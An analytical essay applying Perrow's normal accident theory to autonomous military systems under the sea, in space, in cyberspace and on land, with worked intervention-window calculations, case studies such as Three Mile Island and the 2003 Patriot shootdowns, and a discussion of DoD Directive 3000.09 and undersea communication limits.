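# Complexity and coupling in undersea, space, cyber and land autonomous systems

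## Perrow's accident chart and the four domains

Normal accident theory seeks to explain why some technologies fail even when competent people run them with care. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that two properties of a system matter most. One is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts of the system can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee and cannot easily see. The other is coupling, or how directly and quickly a failure in one part spreads to others. A tightly coupled system has little slack, delay or room for substitution. Perrow expected systems with a lot of both properties to have accidents that no amount of care could rule out.

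Armed forces now delegate work to machines under the sea, in orbit, inside computer networks and on the ground, and the pace of that work varies widely. An undersea vehicle travels at a few knots and may go days without receiving a message, while a defensive program on a network can take thousands of actions in the time an analyst needs to read one alert. Speed affects only part of coupling and has no bearing on complexity, so the fastest machines are not necessarily the closest to Perrow's dangerous combination of complex interactions and tight coupling.

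In Perrow's vocabulary, a normal accident occurs when several small failures interact in unforeseen ways in a complex and tightly coupled system. "Normal" refers to a property of the system, not to how often such accidents happen. His *Normal Accidents* (1999 edition) compares them to death, which is normal for people even though each person dies only once.

### The two axes

Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry published some years after the book, lists eight marks of a complex system. Parts from different steps of the process sit close together. Components share connections, subsystems interlock, and substitutes are scarce. The system has feedback loops, and its controls act on one another. Operators must infer the system's state from indirect evidence, and nobody fully understands some of its processes. A linear system has the opposite traits, including separate parts, dedicated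 connections, direct readings, and well-understood steps.

Perrow illustrates proximity with a shipping accident in which an oil tank and an engine interacted in a way no designer had intended. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, warmed up, and flowed past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

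Shared connections can cause a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. The standard example is a heat exchanger that serves two subsystems. If it breaks, both fail, and the university course handout *Book Review Normal Accidents* points out that the operators then see two sets of symptoms mixed into one. Engineers usually respond by adding backups. Perrow, following an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, thought this often made things worse, because each backup is one more part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium that the builders had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

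Complex systems, in Perrow's sense, are not necessarily those with the most advanced technology. He classed the production of F-16 fighters as linear, though it is far from simple, and universities as complex. Complexity is also a matter of degree, since most interactions in every system are planned and visible. The course handout suggests that linear interactions may make up 90 percent of the total in accident-prone systems and 99 percent in others. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how small the difference might be.

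Coupling has its own tests, and they are mostly practical:

- Can the process wait, or does it run on whether or not anyone attends to it?
- Can people change the order of the steps?
- Is there more than one way to reach the goal?
- Is there slack in supplies, equipment and staff?
- If something breaks, can people improvise a buffer or a substitute, or do they have only what the designers thought of in advance?

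Only the first of these is directly about time. A system can be slow and still fail the other four.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, perhaps a cup of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purifies the plant's secondary cooling water. The moisture probably triggered a false signal that stopped two pumps, and the turbine shut down. Emergency pumps started as they should have, but maintenance workers had left the valves on their lines closed two days earlier, so no water got through. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that might have revealed this. The reactor heated up and shut itself down by inserting its control rods. This stopped the chain reaction, but decaying fission products go on producing heat for days. A relief valve opened to reduce the rising pressure, then stuck open. The light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, because it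 registered the command to close and not the valve's actual position.

All of this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valves after eight minutes but took two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. By then some 32,000 gallons of coolant, a third of what the reactor held, had drained away. Meanwhile, they had cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do, which made matters worse. Perrow reports that over half the core melted, and credits a person who arrived fresh about two hours in with the insight that saved the rest. Three of the four failures had happened before, and Perrow thought the staff would have handled any one of them easily.

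No one could have done much in the first 13 seconds. The operators then had more than two hours, enough time to close a valve, but they could not use it because their instrument readings were misleading. The plant also had no safe stop, a state that a machine can enter and hold without causing harm while people work out what is wrong. Shutting down the reactor was the right response, but the core still needed cooling afterwards. Even here the coupling was not absolute, because the staff later kept coolant moving with two pumps not meant for that job, one of which ran for days.

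Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describes an earlier incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open and operators made the same mistake with the emergency water. That reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity and came to no harm. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo urging the company to alert other plants, but the memo was still passing between departments when the accident in Pennsylvania happened. Perrow concluded that loose coupling gives people time within a plant, but between plants it also makes it harder for them to get news they need.

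### The chart

Perrow plotted the two properties against each other and placed about two dozen kinds of system on the resulting chart. Its four quadrants contain the following:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Tight coupling** | dams, power grids, rail transport, marine transport, airways, some continuous processing (drugs, bread) | nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, genetic engineering, nuclear weapons accidents, space missions, military early warning |
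| **Loose coupling** | assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, junior colleges, single-goal agencies such as the post office | universities, research firms, multi-goal agencies such as welfare departments, mining, military adventures |

The top right cell is the most dangerous. Systems in the other cells are not safe either, but they fail differently. When a dam breaks, people understand what is happening but cannot stop it. University managers are often surprised, but they can nearly always find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. On an assembly line, a fault in the middle does not cause an unexpected problem near the end.

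Two entries in the dangerous quadrant, nuclear weapons accidents and early warning, are already military. On early warning, Perrow recounts a false alarm at NORAD, the North American air defence command, caused by a faulty 46-cent chip in a device that routed messages to command posts. To prove that the line was open, the device constantly sent a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. The chip began turning zeros into twos. NORAD had no monitor showing what it sent out, much as the operators in Pennsylvania could see the command to the valve but not the valve itself. Bomber crews started their engines. Staff could check the message against satellites and radars, which did not depend on the chip. Neither had picked up a launch, so staff rejected the alarm in under three minutes, and did so again when it recurred three days later.

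Perrow also saw a conflict in this quadrant that he never resolved. Tight coupling calls for central control, because there is no time for discussion and only those at the top can see the whole system, but complexity calls for decentralized control, because only the people close to a strange failure have a chance of working out what it is. Remote and autonomous machines make this conflict harder to resolve, because the machine is closest to the failure but has only the responses its designers gave it, while the people with judgement are somewhere else.

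The placements on Perrow's chart are best treated as starting positions. Perrow put marine transport on the linear side, yet his encyclopedia entry names it among the complex and tightly coupled systems to which the theory applies. He also thought that systems could move. The captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, anxious to catch a tide, took a short cut through the Scilly Islands at full speed, met fishing boats, turned too late, and lost more time because he had forgotten that the helm was still on automatic. Perrow thought the hurry itself had used up slack and brought hazards closer together, which pushed the voyage towards the dangerous quadrant. Air traffic control moved the other way once controllers could keep aircraft further apart in narrow lanes. Some critics would give the chart even less weight. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and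 Leveson, 2011) calls Perrow's conclusion overly pessimistic.

### From power plants to weapons

Two reports published in 2016 applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons. Scharre wrote *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva published *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. Both reports cite a 2014 talk by UNIDIR's John Borrie on catastrophic accidents and human control of weapons. According to Scharre, autonomous weapons generally did not exist yet, so the evidence in both reports comes mostly from air defence, aviation, power plants and stock exchanges.

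Scharre's central idea is damage potential, the harm a machine can do before a person corrects it. It grows with the hazard of the task, the speed of engagements, the ammunition on board, the machine's reach, and the delay between the first failure and the correction. A person who must approve each shot keeps that delay short. In Perrow's terms, the person is a buffer, and the machine's wait for approval provides slack.

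The test case is the Patriot, an American air defence missile system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March, a battery mistook a British Tornado for a radar-homing missile, the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft performed badly, and the operator approved the shot. On 2 April, a battery falsely detected a missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the launcher to "ready", apparently without realising that in its current mode this amounted to an order to fire, and the Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18. These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign.

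The people failed as a safeguard both times, but Scharre argues that they still limited the damage because they could see that something had gone wrong and halt the system, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept misreading aircraft. That seems right for the Tornado, where the same conditions could easily have recurred, but is less clear for the F/A-18, where Scharre himself thinks the cause was too rare to repeat.

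It is also doubtful that both shootdowns were normal accidents. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserves the term for cases where everyone tries hard to be safe and the system fails anyway. The first shootdown looks more like ordinary neglect, because the weakness in recognising friendly aircraft had shown up in many training exercises and nobody had fixed it. The second fits the definition much better because it involved a phantom missile and a misunderstood mode.

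UNIDIR has less faith in human operators as a buffer. Its paper cites aviation research in which more automation left operators with a heavier mental load and a poorer grasp of the situation. People also tend to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for contrary evidence, as Army investigators found Patriot crews had done. UNIDIR concludes that pairing people with machines would not by itself prevent accidents, and worries that operators would become scapegoats for systems they could not have understood. UNIDIR and Scharre disagree less than they seem to, because he concedes that supervision means little when the machine acts faster than a person can react or the person cannot tell what it is doing. Both accounts imply that a person needs information as well as time to act as a buffer, and Three Mile Island supports this.

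The second extension of the theory concerns large numbers of identical machines. Human mistakes vary, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one on the same day. Identical machines run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably present in all. Scharre's best example involves eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. According to a retired general he cites, every onboard computer system shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line. This is common-mode failure across a fleet, and it requires no contact between the machines. Human variety may protect somewhat less than Scharre suggests if all the operators trust the same display.

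Scharre also uses the 2011 meltdown at Fukushima to explain common-mode failure. An earthquake cut the plant's grid power, and the tsunami it caused went over the flood walls and knocked out 12 of 13 backup generators. This is a good example of a shared cause, but Perrow denied that Fukushima was a normal accident, because the operating company had chosen to ignore warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. A foreseeable common-mode failure can therefore bring down a system without being a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

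The third extension accounts for an enemy. Everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to work, but in war each side looks for ways to deceive or hijack the other's systems. Each side also hides how its own systems behave, so nobody can test in advance how two opposing machines will interact. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms helped drive the Dow Jones index down by nearly 10 percent within minutes. Regulators afterwards relied on automatic trading halts to contain such falls, but war has no regulator who could impose a halt.

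UNIDIR adds that commanders have reasons to give up safety. They may prefer radio silence to monitoring a weapon, and they do not want it to be too predictable, because an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. Armed forces will therefore sometimes deliberately give up the direct information and good understanding that Perrow's linear systems have.

UNIDIR's paper also says that autonomous weapons will probably be both highly complex and very tightly coupled. This is too quick a judgement on the whole class, because the systems differ in how much time and what means people have to stop them. A robot that can halt in a field and a program that spreads through a network may both have opaque software, but they differ greatly in these respects.

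### Four domains

Scharre defines an autonomous system as one that, once activated, performs a task on its own. The definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. That breadth is useful because accidents can start in steering or collision avoidance as easily as in choosing a target. Autonomy comes in degrees. A machine may wait for approval after each step, continue while a person watches and can interrupt it, or run until it finishes with nobody able to intervene.

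**Undersea.** Some uncrewed undersea vehicles are remotely supervised and others are autonomous. They are slow, and seawater blocks most radio, so their operators may know little about what the vehicles are doing. The closest entry on Perrow's chart is marine transport, which he classed as linear and tightly coupled, but he studied ships with a crew on the bridge.

**Space.** Satellites in low orbit move at more than seven kilometres a second along paths that operators can largely predict, and some now avoid collisions without human approval. Perrow put space missions in the dangerous quadrant, but he traced much of their complexity to the need to keep astronauts alive and bring them home, which does not apply to satellites.

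**Cyber.** An autonomous cyber system is a program that defends or attacks computer networks, and it may act on systems all over the world that run the same software. Perrow's chart has no entry for it. In his later encyclopedia entry, Perrow suggested software failures and missile defences in space as possible additions to the list of risky systems.

**Land.** Ground robots carry supplies, fetch the wounded and sometimes fire weapons, usually over a radio link. The nearest entry on Perrow's chart is "military adventures", presumably meaning operations in the field, which he considered complex but loosely coupled. Ground robots can be loosely coupled too, because they can often stop when something goes wrong.

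Taken at face value, Perrow's chart puts space closest to the dangerous quadrant, followed at some distance by the sea and then the land, and it does not include cyber. This ranking is unreliable for autonomous systems because Perrow was judging the crewed ships and spacecraft of an earlier period. Which domain's autonomous systems come closest to that quadrant depends on how much of the time before irreversible harm is left for a person to decide (the intervention window), what that person can see, whether the machine has a safe stop, and how many other systems share its faults.

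## Intervention windows: latency, tempo and time to effect

People who say a weapon works at "machine speed" may mean any of three things. Latency is how long a message to or from a machine takes to arrive, including any wait for contact. Tempo is the number of consequential actions a machine takes per unit of time. Time to effect is the time between a fault or wrong decision and the point after which nobody can prevent the resulting harm.

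A machine can be fast in one of these respects and slow in another. A sea mine may lie on the bottom for years, but it does its harm within a fraction of a second once a ship sets it off. A household thermostat switches the heating many times a day, but if it fails in winter, the pipes may take a day to freeze. Scharre points out that a thermostat runs fully autonomously while its owner is out, but that an owner who can watch and adjust it from a phone is supervising it. The phone changes the latency but not the speed of the heating.

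### The window for a single harm

The intervention window, W, is the part of the time to effect that remains for a person to decide:

> W = time to effect − (time to notice + message delay + time for a command to act)

The time to notice is how long a person takes to spot the problem after the signs reach them. The message delay includes both the time for the signs to reach the person and the time for the order to get back. The time for a command to act covers what happens after the order arrives, such as a vehicle braking or a ship turning. A person can prevent the harm only if W is longer than the time they need to decide. If W is negative, even an instant decision would come too late.

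In a hypothetical case, a machine's error causes harm after ten minutes. Its operator needs one minute to notice the error and two minutes to decide what to do, and the machine needs 30 seconds to carry out a command. One possible link delivers every message in one second. Another opens only once every six hours, so if errors occur at random times, the average delay before the next contact is three hours.

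| | One-second link | Contact every six hours (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to effect | 600 s | 600 s |
| Time to notice | 60 s | 60 s |
| Message delay, both ways | 2 s | 10,802 s |
| Time for a command to act | 30 s | 30 s |
| **Window (W)** | **508 s** | **−10,292 s** |

With the one-second link, the operator has about eight and a half minutes to make a two-minute decision. With contact every six hours, the window closes almost three hours before the operator learns of the problem, even though the machine moves no faster. The operator can still save the machine if the error occurs in the last 388 seconds before a contact, but fewer than 2% of errors do.

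Slowing the machine down would help little. To give the operator enough time even when an error occurs just after a contact ends, the machine would have to run about 36 times slower, raising the time to effect from ten minutes to a little over six hours. Contact every six minutes would achieve the same at the original speed.

The time to effect is the hardest term in this calculation to estimate. The other terms can be measured in an exercise, but it depends on the fault, and nobody can list all the faults of a complex system in advance. Low Earth orbit is unusual in having a published estimate for one kind of failure. The CRASH Clock gives the expected time to a catastrophic collision if all avoidance manoeuvres stopped.

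### Harm from repeated actions

The window treats harm as a single event, but many machines repeat their mistakes. For them, a rough estimate of the damage is more useful:

> harm before a halt ≈ tempo × harm per action × total time to stop

The total time to stop is the sum of the time to notice, the message delay, the time to decide and the time for the command to act. In the invented example, it is 212 seconds with the one-second link. A machine that makes one wrong move a minute would make three or four before it stopped. With contact every six hours, the same machine would make about 184. A machine that makes 100 wrong moves a second would make 21,200 over the one-second link.

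The busy machine and the rarely contacted machine both do a lot of harm, but for different reasons, so a fix for one would barely help the other. Removing the message delay would prevent 200 of the busy machine's wrong moves, less than one percent of the total, while halving the time its operator takes to notice and decide would prevent 9,000. For the machine contacted every six hours, a quicker operator would prevent only one or two of 184 wrong moves, because nearly all the delay is waiting for contact.

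This estimate is a simplified version of Scharre's damage potential. He also counts the weapon's reach and the ammunition on board, which limit the harm however long the delay lasts. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of ordnance can do far more damage than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous. Because identical machines share flaws, Scharre argues that armed forces should add up the damage potential of all machines of the same type operating at once, which means multiplying the formula by the number of machines.

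The estimate assumes that each wrong action does about the same amount of harm. That assumption is least reliable in tightly coupled systems, where one wrong action can set off others and the total harm may grow much faster than in proportion to elapsed time. In those systems, the formula's result is closer to a minimum.

### Physical delays

Physical limits account for part of the message delay. The table gives one-way travel times, calculated as distance divided by signal speed, and typical waits for satellites that have contact only when they pass over a ground station. It excludes the time equipment takes to encode and process a message.

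| Path | Distance or situation | One-way delay or wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound in seawater (about 1,500 m/s) | 1 km | 0.7 s |
| | 10 km | 7 s |
| | 100 km | 67 s |
| Radio to a satellite 550 km up | 550 km (overhead) to 2,700 km (on the horizon) | 0.002 to 0.009 s |
| Radio to geostationary orbit | about 36,000 km | 0.12 s |
| Wait between ground-station passes, low orbit | polar orbit, station near a pole | about 1.5 hours |
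| | one station at middle latitudes | often several hours |
| Optical fibre on land | 1,000 km | 0.005 s |
| | 10,000 km | 0.05 s |
| Radio link on land | 10 km | 0.00003 s |

Most signal travel times are too short to matter to a person. Even the quarter of a second a message takes to travel up to geostationary orbit and back down is short compared with the time anyone needs to read a warning. The exception is sound in water, which can take a minute in each direction over long distances. Waiting for contact can take much longer. A satellite in low orbit can exchange messages with the ground in milliseconds while a station is in view, but each pass lasts about ten minutes at most, and the satellite may then have no contact for hours unless other satellites relay its signals.

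A link's data rate also matters. At 1,000 bits per second, a rate in the range of underwater acoustic modems, a one-line alarm arrives almost at once, but a 100-kilobyte picture takes more than 13 minutes to send. In the invented example, the operator would receive the alarm with time to spare but the picture too late to use it. Latency measured with short messages therefore understates the delay for anyone who needs more data to judge what is happening.

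On land, distance rarely causes much delay. A radio link carries messages almost instantly until a hill, a building or an enemy jammer interrupts it, and then the delay lasts as long as the interruption. A single latency figure is therefore misleading in war. Planners need to know how long the delay could be in bad conditions, because a fault may well coincide with jamming or even result from it.

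### How long people take

Much of the experimental evidence on taking over from automation concerns cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulated self-driving car. The drivers either watched the road or read a magazine until the car signalled them to take over, in non-urgent situations. The median takeover time was about four and a half seconds for drivers watching the road and six seconds for those reading, but the slowest took more than 20 seconds in both conditions. Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed earlier experiments, many of which staged urgent situations, and found an average of about three seconds.

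The spread of takeover times matters more than the median. If a designer allowed six seconds, about half of the drivers who were reading would not take over in time. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels more than 180 metres in six seconds. Scharre calls a steering wheel "merely the illusion of control" for someone at highway speed in dense traffic, particularly if they are not paying attention. He thinks a wheel and a brake do add safety in a slow car with an attentive driver.

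Operators also need time to regain steady control after they take over. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat and colleagues (2014) used a driving simulator to compare handovers at regular intervals with handovers triggered by the driver looking away from the road. In both conditions, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. That is several times longer than the usual takeover time, even though drivers already know the task well.

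In all these experiments the car alerted the driver when it was time to act. A supervisor who has to spot a fault unaided has a harder task. If they miss the signal, there is no upper limit on how long the fault can go unnoticed. People also get worse at spotting signals with time. The classic test of this decline is in Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). People watched a pointer step round a blank dial once a second and had to report rare double steps. Over a two-hour session, they missed about a sixth of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

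None of these figures transfers directly to weapons. A driver sits in the vehicle and can see out, while the operator of a distant vehicle has a screen and perhaps a few lines of status data. Military operators, however, train for the task. The times for cars are probably closer to a minimum than to a typical value for remote supervision, but this is a judgement. Real figures would have to come from tests with the actual equipment and crews.

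When one crew supervises several machines, a machine that needs help may have to wait. Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy officers, modelled a future attack submarine that controls up to eight uncrewed undersea vehicles. They assumed that one crew could handle one vehicle under continuous human control, three if the vehicles asked for help only as needed, and 18 if they needed no input. With eight vehicles and four crews, raising the number each crew could handle from one to three increased the area searched from 240 to 659 "miles scanned" a day. When each crew could handle 18, two crews achieved the same result.

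The ratios are assumptions, and Landreth and Pfau describe the figure of three as a first approximation. They also assume that attacks with weapons will still need one operator per vehicle. The model still shows why a navy would want each operator to handle more than one vehicle where possible, since every extra person on a submarine needs food, air and a bunk.

The problem arises when several machines need help at once. Suppose one operator had 18 machines like the invented one, each with a one-second link, and all showed the same fault at the same moment. The window is 508 seconds and each decision takes 120, so the operator would get through four machines in time. Simultaneous faults would almost never happen if they were independent, but machines that run the same software can easily share a fault, and then one should expect simultaneous alarms. The operator could do better with a single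 command that halts all 18, if the designers included one.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the US rules on how long and how widely a weapon may act on its own. A weapon must complete its engagements within the timeframe and geographic area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

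This time limit restricts harm even if the communications link fails, because a weapon that has to stop after an hour cannot take longer than that to stop. A weapon that has lost contact cannot ask for further input, so it can only stop. The directive sets no maximum timeframe, so a commander who intends a weapon to patrol a large area for a week can meet the requirement with a week-long limit.

The Department of Defense's previous version, issued in 2012, limited time but not area. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, reads the new wording as a ban on fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that the new version loosens the standard for training and testing, which once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will.

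The Department of Defense glossary defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed so that operators can step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. This is close to the window formula, since it in effect requires W to be longer than the time needed to decide, but it gives no numbers. The glossary also lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure. A remote operator cannot stop a weapon that has lost its link, so the definition is hard to satisfy unless the weapon can also stop itself or someone nearby can switch it off.

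Under US Defense Department policy, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary of defense grants a waiver for urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vessels against sudden or massed attacks are exempt, as long as they do not target people. The 2012 policy applied this exemption only where people were at the same site, which, as Scharre points out, meant that someone could shut the weapon down by hand. The 2023 policy drops this condition and extends the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

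Removing the person beside the weapon takes away the only form of control that had almost no message delay and did not depend on the network, and it does so in situations where intervention windows are shortest. The case for removal is that incoming missiles leave very little time, and putting people next to a weapon only to guard its off switch exposes them to attack.

The directive requires that a weapon's design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that did not change in 2023. It does not require a person to approve every attack, though many people, including some in the armed forces, believe it does. An Army colonel working on defences against drones publicly made this claim in 2021, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply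 wrong". A commander can exercise such judgement before launch, when there is no hurry, by choosing the area and the timeframe. For a weapon with a negative window, a person can exercise it only before launch.

The directive does not cover cyberspace capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms. It therefore does not apply to network-defense software, unarmed satellites that dodge debris or undersea survey vehicles, however short their intervention windows may be.

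All of this describes the January 2023 text, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed as the latest version in March. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy* also argues that the software that selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and said that people routinely confuse the directive's categories, including semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons.

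### The safe stop

A machine can end an engagement without reaching a safe stop, which is a state it can hold without causing harm. A drone that calls off its attack, for example, is still in the air with a warhead and limited fuel. A machine can have an intervention window without having a safe stop, and vice versa.

If a machine reaches a safe stop in time, the intervention window hardly matters, because the harm is no longer approaching and the operator can take an hour or a week to decide. If the machine can stop safely by itself, the message delay and the operator's reaction time no longer affect whether it stops in time. The hypothetical machine with six-hour contact would then be quite safe, as long as it recognised its own error within ten minutes and could stop.

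That condition is hard to meet because a machine whose model of the world is wrong usually has no sign of the error. Loss of contact is much easier to detect, so designers often have machines stop when it happens. This works for a robot that normally receives a message from its operator every second, but a machine that receives one every six hours needs a timeout of at least six hours to avoid stopping on every mission.

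When no signal arrives from the operator, a machine that needs approval for each step (a person "in the loop") stops, while one that runs until someone interrupts it (a person "on the loop") continues. The same operator with the same slow link can therefore be adequate for the first machine, provided it can wait without causing harm, but useless for the second.

Whether an autonomous system can reach a safe state depends on where it is as well as on how it is built. A car that stops in a car park is safe, but one that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is a hazard. The safe state also has to last long enough for someone to intervene. A hovering drone, for example, can wait only until its battery runs out.

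War adds two complications. An enemy who learns that a machine stops when it loses contact can stop it with a jammer, so commanders have a reason to disable the automatic stop. For a defensive weapon, stopping may also cause harm. A ship that shuts down its missile defence because of a suspected fault cannot mistakenly shoot down a friendly aircraft with it, but is exposed to the next real missile. Such a weapon has no state that is safe against both errors, so its crew has to judge which is more likely.

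### Time that people cannot use

A long window is necessary for human control but does not guarantee it. At Three Mile Island, the operators had two hours in which they could have closed a valve. Scharre describes a more recent case, Air France Flight 447, which was four hours out of Rio de Janeiro on 1 June 2009 when its airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots correctly identified the loss of the airspeed readings within 11 seconds. The aircraft was still flying normally, and there was no emergency. The pilots then misread what it was doing and put it into a stall, and it fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

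More than four minutes passed between the disconnection and the impact. The chance to recover ended some time before the impact, but the formula still gives a good window, because there was no message delay and the pilots noticed the original fault almost at once. Scharre partly blames poor displays and automation whose workings the crew could not see. In Perrow's terms, the window measures coupling, but the pilots' trouble was mostly with complexity, so more time would have helped only if something had also corrected their understanding.

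Getting authority to intervene can also take time, and an operator without it may be unable to use the time available. An operator who sees a fault but must wake a commander has to allow time for the commander to respond and for explaining evidence the operator has already been watching for several minutes. The directive requires that supervised weapons be designed so that operators can end an engagement, but whether a junior operator is free to do so without asking depends on orders and on how the last person who did so was treated.

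The formula is most misleading when people approve without judging. Someone who accepts every recommendation within a second needs almost no time to decide, so nearly any window is long enough and the system looks well supervised. Scharre notes in a footnote that his case for human approval assumes an operator with enough information to make an informed decision, not "merely pro forma approval". An armed force cannot distinguish informed from pro forma approval by timing alone, but it could insert recommendations it knows to be wrong into exercises and count how many its operators reject. If they reject hardly any, the system is fully autonomous in practice, however long the window is.

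## Undersea vehicles: slow movement without contact

Undersea vehicles are among the slowest machines to which armed forces have given any independence. *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, reports that they generally cruise at 5 to 10 knots to save their batteries, a pace between a jogger's and a cyclist's. Usually nobody can see what a submerged vehicle is doing, and an order to stop may take a day to reach it. Slow movement therefore does not make these vehicles loosely coupled or especially safe to leave alone, even though a person who saw one going wrong would often have hours to step in.

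### Why messages do not get through

Salt water conducts electricity and therefore absorbs radio waves. At low frequencies, a signal loses about 63% of its strength every 250/√f metres, where f is the frequency in hertz. At 10,000 hertz, in the band navies use to reach submarines, that distance is 2.5 metres, so even a powerful transmitter reaches only a few tens of metres down. At 76 hertz it is nearly 29 metres, but the signal carries hardly any data and the transmitter needs an antenna many kilometres long, so a vehicle can receive these messages but not answer them. Signals from navigation satellites, at more than a billion hertz, fade within about a centimetre, so a vehicle has to put an antenna above the surface to get a position fix.

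Light does little better, since water absorbs and scatters it. That leaves sound, which can travel a long way but carries little data. Higher frequencies carry more data but fade sooner, so engineers have to trade range against data rate. Furgolle describes vehicles that classify sonar contacts on board and send the results as short text messages. With current technology, they can send these messages only over short or medium distances.

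Autosub3, a British research AUV (autonomous underwater vehicle) nearly seven metres long, could send digital data by sound over at most 500 metres. *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) lists a mission on which the ship lost contact with Autosub3 at a depth of 1,180 metres and the vehicle made an unplanned ascent.

A vehicle can communicate by raising a mast, releasing a buoy or towing an antenna just below the surface, though Furgolle thinks none of these suits small craft well. A navy can also lay hydrophones on the seabed and connect them to the shore by optical fibre, as China seems to have done in parts of the South China Sea. This works best in waters the navy already controls.

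### Contact that navies do not want

Operators might leave even a perfect link switched off, because anyone with a hydrophone in range can hear an acoustic message and a mast can show up on radar. A link also gives an enemy a way to jam the vehicle or take it over. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015) therefore separates whether contact is possible from whether it is desirable, and finds a paradox in the second. Silence makes undersea weapons most useful by keeping them hard to find, but it is also the feature that worries UNIDIR most, because it prevents the owners from checking on the weapons, locating them or giving them new orders.

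Silence is a military choice, so better modems would not resolve this. It is also a choice about coupling, because a commander who orders silence gives up the ability to correct a mistake in exchange for a lower risk that the enemy finds the vehicle. The people who would suffer from the mistake may not be the ones who benefit from the secrecy.

UNIDIR is most concerned about missions in which a weapon lies in wait for a long time. Meanwhile, a government may change its aims or the war may end, and the weapon would receive no indication of either.

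### Recalling a vehicle

Suppose a navy sends out an armed vehicle that makes contact once every 24 hours, and the government then calls off the attack. No fault has to be detected, so only the message delay and the vehicle's response time matter in the window formula. If the decision comes at a random moment between contacts, the recall is delayed by 12 hours on average and 24 at most. If the attack is due T hours after the decision, and T is no more than 24, the chance that the recall arrives in time is T/24, or one in four when the attack is six hours away.

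Slowness does help when the vehicle has to travel to its target. If it is 60 nautical miles away when the order changes, it will take six hours to arrive at 10 knots and 12 hours at 5 knots, so halving the speed raises the chance of a successful recall from 25% to 50%. But a weapon lying in wait does not travel to its target, so how soon it does harm depends on when a ship comes past, not on its own speed.

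These figures assume that every contact works. If one in four fails, because of bad weather or a patrol boat overhead, the average wait rises to 20 hours, and one recall in 16 takes more than two days.

The obvious remedy is permission to attack that expires, a version of the time limit in Directive 3000.09 that restarts at each contact. A vehicle that may attack only within 48 hours of its last successful contact will stop being a threat after that, whether or not the recall reaches it. However, it must regularly risk detection to stay useful. A large vehicle could shorten the wait between contacts by towing an antenna that listens all the time, since listening reveals much less than transmitting. The 12-hour average wait depends on how a navy chooses to operate, and it could be much shorter for some craft.

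### Faults out of sight

Perrow's test considers complexity as well as coupling. Much of an undersea vehicle's complexity comes from having to infer almost everything about its surroundings. The vehicle itself seems fairly simple, with a motor, some fins, a battery, sensors and a plan.

A submerged vehicle estimates its position from its own movements, and small errors add up. With an error of 0.5% of the distance travelled, a vehicle moving at 5 knots would be more than a kilometre off after a day. It can correct the estimate by surfacing, measuring its distance from beacons or matching the seabed to a map, but each method may be unavailable on a secret mission. Any rule that confines a weapon to a geographic area depends on this estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the vehicle can leave its area while every instrument indicates that it is inside.

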